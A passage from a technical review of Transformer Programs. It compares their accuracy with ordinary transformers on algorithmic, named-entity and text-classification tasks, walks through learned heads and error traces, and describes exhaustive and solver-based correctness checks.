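| 20,000 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| 50,000 | 75.7 | 54.9 | 88.9 | 50.5 |
| 100,000 | 78.0 | 51.0 | 89.7 | 50.6 |

Only reversal improves much with more data. With a vocabulary of 8, it rises from 41.3% to 78.0%, still far below its score on short strings. Sorting stops improving after 10,000 examples, and frequency ranking stays at about 50% regardless of the amount of data. At the largest size, double histogram ends at 46.6%, down from 65.5%.

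The extra examples themselves may not have helped reversal. If the students kept training for 250 epochs, a data set twenty times as large also meant about twenty times as many weight updates. Annealing would then have been slower, leaving the model much longer to settle its choices, which could help if it was failing on its own training data.

The two student experiments share one condition, because 20,000 examples is the default dataset size, so comparing those runs gives a rough idea of the noise. Reversal scored 62.84% and 65.6% at vocabulary 8 and length 16, and 42.06% and 47.2% at the largest size. Frequency ranking scored 53.76% and 49.0% at the largest size, and double histogram differed by almost 11 points at the middle size. Sochirca and colleagues attribute the fall in reversal from 54.9% to 51.0% after 50,000 examples to overfitting, but a change of four points is within this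 noise, and extra data normally reduces overfitting.

### A modified program, and two baselines that disagree

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang and colleagues try to close the gap by changing the attention heads and the training method. Each categorical head mixes its strict matching rule with a graded score for how well query and key fit. They also add position information to the numbers that numerical heads sum, and use a different method for sharpening the blended choices during training. They tested the result on reversal, sorting and frequency ranking at the same three sizes.

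On reversal, the modified programs score 99.99%, 83.11% and 59.35% as the size increases. They beat the 2023 programs by 18 points at the middle size and 11 points at the largest, and both gaps exceed the noise in the student runs. The evidence of improvement is weaker for sorting. At the largest size, the modified programs score 87.6%, compared with 81.81% for the 2023 programs. But the unmodified programs of Sochirca and colleagues reached 88.09%, and 88.7% with a data set of 10,000 examples, the number of training examples that Lai-Dang and colleagues list.

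Lai-Dang and colleagues also claim that their programs consistently beat ordinary transformers on sorting, which would mean their ordinary transformers scored below 87.6% at the largest size. In the 2023 comparison, ordinary transformers beat Transformer Programs on sorting, so they should have scored above 81.81% at that size. Both can be true there. They can hardly both be true at the shortest size, where the ordinary transformer would have to score above 99.83% to fit the 2023 result and below 99.86% to fit the 2025 claim, and a lead that small is a tie.

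The disagreement is larger on the other two tasks. The 2023 gap of more than 50 points requires an ordinary transformer to score above 98% on reversal or above 99% on frequency ranking. Lai-Dang and colleagues write that frequency ranking is a challenge for all models, so their ordinary transformers can't have been close to 99% on it at the largest size. On reversal, they write that their programs degrade less than the "baselines". If the baselines include ordinary transformers, and not only the unmodified Transformer Programs, then the ordinary transformers must have fallen below about 60% at the largest size, and the two papers disagree on at least one of the tasks.

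The choice of baseline can change which model is ahead. If the 2023 gap was on reversal, the modified programs would trail the 2023 ordinary transformer by at least 39 points at the largest size. On the plural reading, they would be ahead of the 2025 baseline.

The two papers describe nearly the same baseline. Lai-Dang and colleagues search the same numbers of layers and heads as Friedman and colleagues, and use the same hidden dimension, learning rate, batch size and maximum number of epochs. But they list fewer training examples and don't mention keeping the best epoch, and either difference could make an ordinary transformer perform worse than it can. Their ordinary transformers also score lower than those of Friedman and colleagues on all five language data sets that both papers use. This makes an undertrained baseline the more likely explanation and the larger 2023 gap more credible.

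## Named-entity recognition and text classification

Ordinary transformers score much higher than Transformer Programs when algorithmic inputs get longer, but the two score about the same on English text. Friedman and colleagues compared them on five English data sets. One tests named-entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a sentence and labels each as a person, an organisation, a location or something else. The other four test text classification, in which a model gives a whole text one label.

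### Words as categorical variables

The algorithmic tasks use only a few symbols, so one categorical variable can hold any token. That doesn't work for English, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the variable would need 10,000 values and each attention head would have to learn a predicate table with 100 million entries.

Friedman and colleagues instead describe each word by several small variables, and training decides which value each word takes in each of them. The variables have 32 values for entity recognition and 64 for classification. The best entity recogniser uses four of them, which allows 32⁴ (about a million) combinations, easily enough to give each of 10,000 words its own. Training doesn't have to use that freedom, as these entries from a learned classifier of questions show:

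| Word | Variable 0 | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 7 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| year | 7 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| people | 7 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| when | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| date | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

All five words have the value 7 for variable 0, so a head that reads only this variable treats them alike. "When" and "date" agree on all four variables, so swapping one for the other never changes the program's answer.

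Friedman and colleagues initialise the word variables with GloVe vectors rather than random values. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers computed from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so the model starts with some information about which words are related. The ordinary transformers in the comparison start from the same vectors.

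The vocabulary is the 10,000 most common words, and a single "unknown" symbol replaces all others. For entity recognition, Friedman and colleagues also replace every run of digits with a number symbol, so "19.99" becomes "#.#". They keep only sentences of at most 30 words (32 tokens with the start and end markers), and the limit for classification is 64 words. The models for language tasks have no numerical heads, so they can't count. Each layer of the entity recogniser has four or eight categorical heads and one lookup table.

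### Finding names in news articles

The entity data come from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of Reuters news sentences with 14,041 for training, 3,250 for validation and 3,453 for testing. Every word has a label, so the labels for "Wasim Akram flew to New York" are begin-person, inside-person, none, none, begin-location and inside-location. A name counts as found only if the model gets both its type and its exact boundaries right, so marking only "York" as a location counts as one missed name and one false one.

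Token accuracy would therefore be misleading here. *Diffusion-MF* (Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh, 2026) reports that 83.3% of the training words belong to no name, so a model that never marks a name would still be right on that share of them. The usual measures are precision P (the share of marked names that are correct), recall R (the share of true names that the model finds) and F1, which is 2PR/(P + R).

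The table gives these scores in percent for the 2023 experiment and for the rerun by Lai-Dang and colleagues, who also tested their modified architecture. The per-word baseline gives each word its most common label in the training data, regardless of context.

| Study | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Per-word baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
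| Friedman and colleagues | Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Transformer Program | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Modified Transformer Program | 77.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

In the 2023 results, all three models have nearly the same precision, and the Transformer Program leads because it finds more of the names. The per-word baseline finds only 55% of them. News often contains new names, and Floquet and colleagues report that 12% of the test words, including some numbers, never occur in the training sentences, so the baseline has no evidence about them. A model that reads the neighbouring words can still guess that an unknown word after "Mr" is a surname.

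The Transformer Program's 5.6-point lead over the ordinary transformer is too large to be noise. Floquet and colleagues found that a plain transformer's F1 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about half a point. Friedman and colleagues modestly describe the result as "on par" and don't explain the lead.

Part of the Transformer Program's lead may come from a wider search. Its grid has 54 combinations of settings and the ordinary transformer's has 18, each with three seeds, so the best program came from 162 runs and the best ordinary transformer from 54. The ordinary transformer had a different advantage, because it could again keep its best epoch. Forcing words into a few classes may also help the program on new text by making it harder to memorise a training set of only 14,000 sentences.

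The rerun reproduces the program's F1 to within 0.3 points, but the ordinary transformer in the rerun scores 3.9 points lower than in 2023 and barely beats the per-word baseline. The program's 9-point lead in the rerun therefore probably overstates its advantage. The modified architecture does no better than the original on this task.

### How the program tells places from organisations

The best program has two layers with eight heads each. Its final classifier takes 23 variables as input: the four word variables, the position, sixteen head outputs and two lookup-table outputs. Each variable has 32 values and there are nine possible labels, so the classifier has 6,624 weights. That is too many to read individually, so Friedman and colleagues focused on one common confusion, between locations and organisations, and looked for the features whose weights differ most between those two labels.

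Many of the top features are values of the word variables, so the program often classifies a word by its identity. Others come from heads that attend to neighbouring words. One first-layer head copies word variable 3 from the previous position, and a copied value of 3 raises the score for "location". The most common words with that value include "at", "AT", "In" and "At", so the program is more likely to label a name as a location when it follows "at" or "in".

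The actual rule is a little cruder, because the same class also contains "Saturday" and "match", so a name that follows "Saturday" gets the same push towards "location". Another class of variable 3 neatly groups "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", but others are mixed. One puts the surname "Akram" together with "TORONTO", "BALTIMORE" and "BOSTON". The unknown-word symbol shares a class with "Johnson" and "Morris", which is sensible because many rare words in news text are surnames.

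The head's rule for finding the previous word is also less general than it sounds, because training has to fit a separate row of the predicate for each position ("if the position is 5, attend to position 4"). Floquet and colleagues report a median training sentence length of 10 words, so the rows for late positions are fitted on far fewer examples than those for early ones.

A reader can check each of these rules individually, but together they don't form a procedure for recognising names. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that on complex tasks the program is a collection of separately readable features rather than a single algorithm. Lai-Dang and colleagues list typical errors, such as labelling "Apple Inc." as a location or getting the boundaries of "New York City" wrong, but they don't count how often each kind occurs.

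### The distance from pretrained models

The ordinary transformer that the Transformer Program beats is small, with three layers, four heads per layer and 128 numbers per word. Apart from the GloVe vectors, it learns only from the 14,041 training sentences. Modern entity recognisers instead start from a language model already trained on a very large amount of text and fine-tune it for the task.

Floquet and colleagues trained transformers of at least 20 million weights on the task alone and also fine-tuned BERT-large, a pretrained model from 2019. They used the same labelling methods for both, so comparing the results shows how much pretraining contributes. Straková and Straka (2025), in *NameTag 3*, fine-tuned a pretrained model of 355 million weights and collected the best published scores for comparison.

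| Model | Pretrained part | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, Friedman and colleagues | word vectors | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program, Friedman and colleagues | word vectors | 76.1 |
| Plain transformer, Floquet and colleagues | none | 69.7 |
| The same, with impossible label sequences ruled out | none | 73.8 |
| Their best model without pretraining | none | 80.7 |
| BERT-large with the plain labelling method | whole language model | 91.8 |
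| NameTag 3, Straková and Straka | whole language model | 94.1 |
| Best published score they cite | whole language model | 94.6 |

The Transformer Program is 18 points behind NameTag 3. It misses about 28% of the names, and roughly one in five of the names it marks is wrong. The comparison isn't exact because Friedman and colleagues removed long sentences and the other two groups didn't. More than 5% of the test sentences have over 30 words. But the pretrained scores agree closely across sources. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists published scores of 91.7 for a basic BERT tagger and 93.0 to 93.6 for four systems with more elaborate designs.

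Pretraining alone can account for a gap of this size. When Floquet and colleagues replaced their plain transformer with BERT-large, F1 rose by 22 points. Nobody seems to have pretrained a Transformer Program on large amounts of text, so it is unknown how much the restrictions would reduce performance at that scale.

The much larger plain transformer of Floquet and colleagues reached 69.7, close to the 70.5 of Friedman and colleagues' 2023 baseline, so the baseline was a fair example of its kind. But methods that also consider how neighbouring labels fit together reached 78.9 to 80.7 without pretraining. The Transformer Program labels each word separately, so the parity claim holds for the simplest kind of small transformer but not for the best small models.

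The Transformer Program compares more favorably with prompted chat models, but this comparison means little because their scores depend heavily on how they are prompted. Straková and Straka got an F1 of 74.0 from the 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 with five examples and 68.0 with none, both below the Transformer Program. GPT-3 scores 90.0 in the 2026 table of published results.

### Four classification tasks

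The classification sets are TREC (questions, sorted into six types by the kind of answer they ask for), MR (film reviews, positive or negative), Subj (subjective or objective sentences) and AG News (news texts on four topics). To classify a text, the model averages the final embeddings of all its words and applies one linear classifier to the average. The score for a class c is therefore

s_c = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ w_c(v, xᵢᵥ)

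where N is the number of words, xᵢᵥ is the value of variable v at word i, and w_c is the weight of that value for class c. In other words, each word casts a vote and the model averages the votes. Without attention heads and lookup tables, the result would depend only on which words occur and how many there are. Word order can matter only through heads, or through lookup tables that read the position.

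The baseline for these tasks is a naive Bayes bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study | Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Bag of words | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Transformer Program | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
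| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Transformer Program | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Modified Transformer Program | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

In the 2023 results, Transformer Programs and ordinary transformers score within a point of each other on MR, Subj and AG News. The bag-of-words model is also within a point of both on MR and Subj, where it beats the ordinary transformer, but it trails them by 1.2 and 2.1 points on AG News. These three datasets barely test whether a model can use word order, so similar scores on them are weak evidence that the restrictions on Transformer Programs don't reduce accuracy. The differences on MR and Subj are at most 0.7 points, which would be within the noise even with 2,000 test sentences.

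TREC is the only dataset on which both transformers clearly beat the bag-of-words model, by 10.8 and 13.8 points. Word order isn't the only source of this margin, because the transformers also start from GloVe vectors, which can help with words that are rare in TREC's 5,452 training questions. The bag-of-words model has no information about words absent from its training data.

TREC is also the only one where the ordinary transformer leads by as much as three points. Its standard test set has 500 questions, and all six TREC scores in the table are multiples of 0.2 points, as they should be with that number. The ordinary transformer thus got 443 questions right and the Transformer Program 428, a difference of 15 questions. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

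√(0.886 × 0.114/500 + 0.856 × 0.144/500) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points. The gap is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time.

Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more sensitive. The ordinary transformer made 57 errors and the Transformer Program made 72. The difference would pass the usual 5% threshold only if both models missed at least 36 of the same questions. That is possible, since some questions are hard for any small model, but Friedman and colleagues don't publish the individual answers.

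The TREC results also vary between training runs. In the rerun, the Transformer Program beats the ordinary transformer by 0.8 points, or four questions, reversing the original order. The ordinary transformer's score differs by 5.2 points between the two papers, which is more than the original gap between the two models. The rerun's baselines are weaker throughout, so it doesn't prove that the program is better, but the TREC results are too noisy to show that the restrictions reduce accuracy either.

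On AG News, which has about 7,600 test texts, the ordinary transformer's 0.9-point lead in 2023 is about two standard errors, so the difference could be real but small. The rerun reverses that order too.

### How the question classifier uses attention

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the TREC program with a question that starts with "how many people" and later contains the word "world". The correct class is "number". The first three words count most strongly toward it, but most of the other words do too, including "world", which on its own would suggest "location".

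A second-layer head changes the vote of "world" from "location" to "number". The head uses variable 2 of the current word to choose a position, which for most values is the first or fourth word of the sentence, and copies variable 0 from there. In this question the copied value is 7, which is shared by "how", "when", "year", "date" and "people". The classifier treats a 7 from this head as evidence for "number", and this outweighs the evidence for "location" from the word itself.

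The head works because the first few words of a question tend to reveal its type. It passes that information to the rest of the sentence, and since the model averages over all words, this gives the opening words extra weight. The head uses word order only in this simple way, and it would probably help less when the question word comes in the middle of the question.

The printed rule covers only 16 values of variable 2, although Friedman and colleagues report a cardinality of 64 for these tasks. The program shown may therefore be smaller than the one that produced the published score.

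Lai-Dang and colleagues measured the length of the classification programs. The original architecture produces 5,520 lines for TREC, 3,972 for MR, 3,065 for Subj and 1,881 for AG News, compared with 991 for entity recognition. Their modified version needs 827 lines for TREC and 773 for MR, but its program for AG News is only about 5% shorter. It is more accurate than the original only on MR, so its main benefit on language tasks is shorter code. The line counts include branches and function calls but exclude the classifier's weights and the table of word variables, which has tens of thousands of entries. A reader needs both the weights and the table to follow a prediction.

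### Later work on language

The 2025 rerun appears to be the only later study that trains Transformer Programs on natural language. Lee and colleagues' 2026 experiments cover only algorithmic tasks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for extracting programs from ordinary transformers after training, but it covers models that each learned a single synthetic task and leaves language models to future research.

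All the language results so far also come from tasks that output either one label per word or one per text. Lai-Dang and colleagues note that translation and summarisation would require generating text of variable length, which neither their version nor the original can do, and that it is unclear how to add this ability while keeping the program readable.

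## What the learned code does

A reader can understand individual features of the entity recogniser and the question classifier, but cannot follow either program as a single procedure. The programs for algorithmic tasks range from a pair of attention heads that a reader can follow completely to networks of 96 components, where reading the code explains little beyond individual answers.

### Two heads that solve a task

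The cleanest program solves Friedman and colleagues' small demonstration task, in which the model must recall the number that followed a letter earlier in the string. Within a string, the same number always follows a given letter, so the model can use any earlier occurrence. The model's two heads can attend only to the current position and earlier ones.

The first head uses `positions` as both query and key. Its predicate pairs each position with the one before it, so the head copies the previous token. The second head uses `tokens` as its query and the first head's output as its key. A letter therefore matches any position where the first head has copied that same letter, which is the position of the number that came right after it. The second head then copies that number. For "a1b2b2a", with a start marker in front, the two heads compute the following:

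| Position | Token | First head copies | Second head attends to | Second head copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 (no match) | start |
| 1 | a | start | 0 (no match) | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | 0 (no match) | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | 0 (no match) | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | 0 (no match) | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | 0 (no match) | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row gives the answer, 1. At positions 1 and 3 the letters are new, so the second head defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can turn into the "unknown" symbol. Interpretability researchers had already described this pair of heads in transformers and called them "induction heads".

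The first head's rule has a mistake. The longest strings have ten tokens, and at position 9 the head copies the start marker instead of the token at position 8. This never causes a wrong answer, because position 9 always holds a letter, and the second head needs the first head's output only at the positions that hold numbers (2, 4, 6 and 8), where the rule is correct. A reader can therefore establish that the two heads find the right number in every string of the trained length, which no test sample could prove. This check is useful because Friedman and colleagues chose the best of five runs by its loss on the test set, so the perfect test score is not quite an independent measure.

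### A flag for mismatched brackets

For the Dyck-2 task, which has two types of bracket, Friedman and colleagues picked out a three-part circuit from a larger program. The circuit detects an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type, as in "(}" or "{)".

The first part is again a head that copies the previous token. The second is a lookup table that takes the current token and the copied one and sorts the pair into one of four classes, with arbitrary numbers as names. Class 13 means a mismatched pair. The third part is a head in the second layer. At nearly every position, it finds the closest 13 at or before that position and copies it. If there is none, it copies the class of the start marker, which is 7. For the string "()(}()" the circuit gives this:

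| Position | Bracket | Pair class | Second-layer head copies | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 7 | 7 | P |
| 2 | ) | 0 | 7 | T |
| 3 | ( | 0 | 7 | P |
| 4 | } | 13 | 13 | F |
| 5 | ( | 0 | 13 | F |
| 6 | ) | 0 | 13 | F |

The second-layer head makes the label F persist. Position 6 completes a matching pair, so a model that checked only neighbouring brackets would detect no error there.

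A 13 always means the string is invalid, because a closing bracket must match an opening bracket that comes immediately before it. But the circuit misses many invalid strings. In "({}}", the last bracket should close the "(", but the bracket before it is another "}", so no mismatched pair appears. The circuit also cannot detect a string that starts with a closing bracket. Other parts of the program have to catch these cases.

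The second-layer head also has an exception at position 3, where it searches for class 4 instead of 13. Class 4 consists mostly of two closing brackets in a row, which make any three-bracket prefix invalid. But the class also includes a "{" after a ")", so the head returns the same 4 for "(){", which is a valid prefix. The classifier has to use other features to tell these cases apart.

Even an incomplete rule like this covers many strings. About 89% of fifteen-bracket strings drawn uniformly from the four symbols contain at least one mismatched neighbouring pair. The pair isn't always what first makes the string invalid, since half of all strings drawn this way already fail at the first bracket, but the frequency of such pairs helps explain how rules about neighbours can give high token accuracy on this task.

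### A count that relies on short inputs

The double-histogram task is to count, for each token, the distinct values that occur as often as it does. Friedman and colleagues show one numerical head from a learned program and the lookup table that uses its output. The head counts how often the token at each position occurs in the input. This is the sensible first step, and the hand-written RASP program by Weiss and colleagues also starts with it, then marks the first occurrence of each token.

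The learned lookup table then outputs 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is higher. In the classifier, an output of 0 raises the scores of the answers 1 and 2 and lowers those of larger answers, while an output of 4 raises the scores of answers above 1.

This works as a guess because the inputs have at most seven values. If a token occurs several times, there is little room left for other tokens to occur equally often. The quality of the guess can be worked out by counting all inputs of seven values drawn from six symbols:

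| Token's own count | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 40% | 27% |
| 2 or more | 52% | 31% | 17% | 0% |

The answer is 1 or 2 for 83% of tokens that occur more than once, and above 1 for 91% of tokens that occur once. The rest of the program has to supply the exact answer, which it does for 98.4% of tokens. Guessing from whether a token repeats is less accurate on longer inputs. If an input of twelve values contains each of the six symbols twice, the answer for every token is 6, but the classifier would treat the repetition as evidence for 1 or 2.

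### Sorting by votes

The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined has two layers with four heads each, gets more than 99% of tokens right, and takes about 300 lines of Python, excluding the classifier weights. It works differently from a textbook sorting method, which compares values with one another, as the RASP solution does with its "less than" rule.

One of its first-layer heads uses `positions` as the query and `tokens` as the key. At positions 1 and 2, it searches the input for a 1, and at positions 3 to 6, it searches for a 4. If it finds the value, it copies it, and the classifier then raises that value's score as the answer at that position. The head only checks for a small value at the early positions and a large one at the later positions, without comparing any two values.

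The input [2,1,4,0,4,3] sorts to [0,1,2,3,4,4]. At positions 1 and 2, the head finds a 1 and raises the score of 1, but the correct outputs are 0 and 1. At positions 3 to 6, it finds a 4 and raises the score of 4, but the correct outputs are 2, 3, 4 and 4. The head therefore raises the score of a wrong number at three of the six positions, and the other features must outweigh it there.

The vote's reliability depends on the position. Among random lists of six values that contain a 4, the correct output is 4 at position 6 in every list, at position 5 in 47%, at position 4 in 13%, and at position 3 in 2%. The classifier also has weights for the position itself, which can lower the score of 4 at position 3 and raise it at position 6. Adding up many weak hints like these can get nearly every token right on short lists, but it is not a general sorting rule.

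Parts of the program are less crude. Friedman and colleagues stepped through it on a test example with an ordinary Python debugger and found two heads, one in each layer, that together carry a token from an early position to the later positions and a token from a late position to the earlier ones. They describe the learned solutions as a mixture of brittle heuristics and sensible strategies.

Oosterlaar and colleagues, reading the same 300-line program as outsiders, had a harder time following its logic because it had so many functions and branches. They expected a debugger to help but thought that really understanding the program would still take a lot of effort. They acknowledged that their inexperience with RASP may have contributed to the difficulty. They also gave up on drawing firm conclusions from the programs they trained themselves. A program of this size can evidently be hard to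 read even if a reader can follow any single line.

### How long the programs are and what the heads use

The 300-line program is one of the shorter ones. Friedman and colleagues list the length of their best program for each benchmark task before and after an automatic clean-up, which removes branches that can never run and merges branches with the same result. It also makes the most common output of each lookup table the default, so the code doesn't need to list the inputs that produce it. In their table, the number of components is the number of heads and lookup tables per layer times the number of layers.

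| Task | Components | Lines before clean-up | Lines after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 6 | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 18 | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sorting | 36 | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Frequency ranking | 36 | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Reversal | 30 | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Dyck-2 | 24 | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |
| Dyck-1 | 30 | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |

These counts include the basic library functions that every program needs, which make up a larger share of the shortest program than of the others. The two bracket programs are by far the longest before clean-up, although they don't have the most components. Their variables have 16 values instead of 8, so a lookup table over two categorical variables has 256 possible inputs instead of 64. Much of this extra code is repetition, and the seven programs differ much less in length after clean-up.

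A program's length is a poor guide to its accuracy. The frequency-ranking program has about as many lines as the sorting program, but it gets 76% of tokens right, compared with 99.8% for the sorting program.

Because every head reads named variables, Friedman and colleagues could also count how often the heads use each one, in programs with three layers of eight heads across all seven tasks. In the first layer, most categorical heads use `positions` as both query and key and copy `tokens`, like the previous-token heads above. In later layers, `positions` is still the most common key, but the heads are more likely to copy the output of an earlier head. Numerical heads use positions less and rely more on tokens and on the outputs of earlier heads and lookup tables.

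Because the programs often use positions, a rule such as "copy the previous token" needs a separate row for each position, as in the entity recogniser. The wrong row at position 9 in the first program was harmless only because of how the task is built. A program made of such rows also has no rule for positions beyond the trained length.

### A wrong ranking, step by step

Lee and colleagues used the code to find out why their frequency-ranking program got a particular answer wrong. The program has four layers, each with 16 heads and 8 lookup tables, for a total of 96 components. Its code is 2,145 lines long, including blank lines and comments. Given the input [1,3,4,3,4,4,4], where 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once, the program returned [4,4,1] instead of [4,3,1].

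The error is at the second position of the answer. One first-layer numerical head counts the 4s in the input and supplies that count to positions 1 and 2. The count is 4, which is right. Its weight in the classifier is about −2.146 for answer 3 and −0.361 for answer 4 (the published contributions divided by 4). Lee and colleagues separated the count's contribution from the sum of all the others:

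| Contribution at the second position | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other terms | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s times its weight | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The last column is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Without the count, answer 3 leads by 0.097. The count takes 8.584 off answer 3 but only 1.445 off answer 4, which puts 4 ahead by 7.043. With the other terms unchanged, even a count of 1 would have reversed the original lead. The program counts correctly on this input, and the error comes from the count's weight in the final decision. The same study includes a simpler case of this kind, a histogram program that counts seven correctly but has no label for seven.

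Lee and colleagues then examined a program trained on more data, with many more ties between values. It has 2,022 lines and the same number of components, and it returned [4,1,1] for the same input. The corresponding numerical head now counts how often the token at its own position occurs instead. The second position of the input holds a 3, so the count is 2, which is again correct. The weights are about −4.064 for answer 3 and 1.071 for answer 1.

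| Contribution at the second position | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All other terms | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Count of 3s times its weight | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

This time, answer 3 is ahead by 5.536 before the count and behind by 4.735 after it. The new program therefore makes a different mistake by the same route. It was close to repeating the old one, as the totals for all six values show:

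| Answer | First program | Retrained program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.158 | 6.733 |
| 1 | 10.887 | 13.771 |
| 2 | 3.830 | −11.908 |
| 3 (correct) | 7.310 | 9.036 |
| 4 | 14.353 | 13.766 |
| 5 | −8.655 | −21.472 |

In the retrained program, answer 1 scores less than 0.005 higher than answer 4. The correct answer has the third-highest score in both programs, so the first program would have chosen 1 even if something had ruled out a second 4. The two-way comparison explains why 4 scored higher than 3, but not why 1 did. Both programs also list a value twice, which no correct ranking does. The classifier chooses the answer at each position separately, so it has no step that prevents repeats.

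A classifier that only takes a weighted sum of counts can find the most frequent value, by giving each value a score that rises with its own count, but it can't always find the second most frequent. For example, c is the second most frequent value in both [a,a,a,a,c] and [b,b,b,b,c]. A classifier that chose c for both inputs would also have to choose it for the average of their counts, which is two a's, two b's and one c, even though c is third there. Earlier parts of the program therefore have to compare the counts before the classifier adds everything up, and the 32 lookup tables are the natural place for that.

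The trace separates one term of the final sum, but the same count may also feed into later heads and tables, whose effects are included in "all other terms". Removing the head could change those effects too, so the trace doesn't establish everything the head causes. Lookup tables combine intermediate values, and different inputs can take different branches through the code. The first program's classifier also has close to 4,000 weights, which the line count leaves out. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis explains the errors on particular inputs and does not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program.

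Friedman and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2023, conceding that learned programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive". They suggested developing tools that analyse the programs automatically and training methods that favour ones people can understand.

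## Checking programs on every input

Tracing the code explains one wrong answer at a time, but it can't show that a two-thousand-line program is right on every other input. If the inputs are short enough, a computer can check this without anyone understanding the code. Lee and colleagues ran some models on every legal input, and for others they used a solver to search for an input that produces a wrong answer. Both methods judge the output by the definition of the task, not by the labels in the training data.

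### Running every input, or solving for a failure

A histogram input at the benchmark size has one to seven values from six symbols, which gives 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible inputs. An exhaustive check runs the model on each of them and compares the whole output with the right answer. If there are no mismatches, the model is correct for those symbols and lengths, but not necessarily for inputs of eight values.

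The other method uses Z3, a solver that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them. It either finds such values, proves that none exist, or stops without an answer. *Program Verification*, a tutorial for Z3, applies the technique to bubble sort, a textbook sorting routine. For Transformer Programs, Lee and colleagues used Transformer Program Verification, an existing framework published on GitHub in 2025. It rebuilds the hard model from its weights, translates the heads, lookup tables and classifier into conditions, and adds the condition that the output is wrong.

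Suppose an invented histogram program takes two values as input and always outputs 1. Z3 searches for an input that meets four conditions: each value is between 0 and 5, the correct count is 2 if the values are equal and 1 otherwise, the program's output is 1, and the output differs from the correct count. Any input with two equal values meets all four, so Z3 might return [0,0] as a counterexample. If the program instead output 2 whenever the values were equal and 1 otherwise, its output would be correct for every input, and Z3 would report that no counterexample exists.

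Each Z3 query covers a single input length. When Z3 finds a candidate counterexample, the procedure runs the extracted Python program on it and accepts it only if the program gives a wrong answer. Otherwise, the procedure excludes that candidate and searches again, up to twenty times. If it reaches that limit or runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

Running the Python code on the inputs Z3 finds protects against false alarms but not against missed errors. If the translation into conditions is faulty, Z3 could find no failing input even though one exists, which would leave no candidate to run. An exhaustive check avoids this problem because it runs the model itself.

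The solver's definition of a correct answer can also be too weak. For frequency ranking, it requires the output to list every distinct value from most to least frequent, but it leaves out the rule for ties. An output that fails this check is wrong, but a program could pass it and still put tied values in the wrong order.

### Histogram: a missing label

Lee and colleagues' best histogram program, with four layers, two heads and two lookup tables per layer, got every output right on its sampled test set. The check then found that it fails on an input of seven 4s, where it outputs 6 at every position instead of 7.

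One numerical head in the program counts how often the token at each position occurs, and its count of 7 is right. But the classifier's weight table only has columns for labels that occurred in the training data, which were the answers 1 to 6, so no set of weights could have produced a 7.

Only six of the 335,922 inputs need that label, one for each symbol. If every input were equally likely to be sampled, a training set of 16,000 would include none of the six about 75% of the time, and a test set of 2,000 would include none about 96% of the time.

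Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same size, trained from a different seed, on all 335,922 inputs. It failed on 42 of them:

| Most frequent value occurs | Inputs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5 times | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 times | 216 | 36 |
| 7 times | 6 | 6 |

The missing label can't explain the 36 failures in the middle row, since the classifier already had a label for 6. Those inputs are also rare, so the model had little training on them.

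To correct this, Lee and colleagues retrained the whole model on data with more high counts. They replaced 45% of the randomly sampled examples with constructed ones. In 60% of the constructed examples, all the values were identical, and in the rest one value filled at least half of the positions. All five retrained models, one per seed, were correct on all 335,922 inputs.

They also traced how one of the retrained programs handles seven copies of 4. One head counts 7 at each position, and a later one adds up those counts over the seven positions to get 49. The classifier then scores the answers at the first position as follows:

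| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count (7) times its weight | 8.769 | −7.019 |
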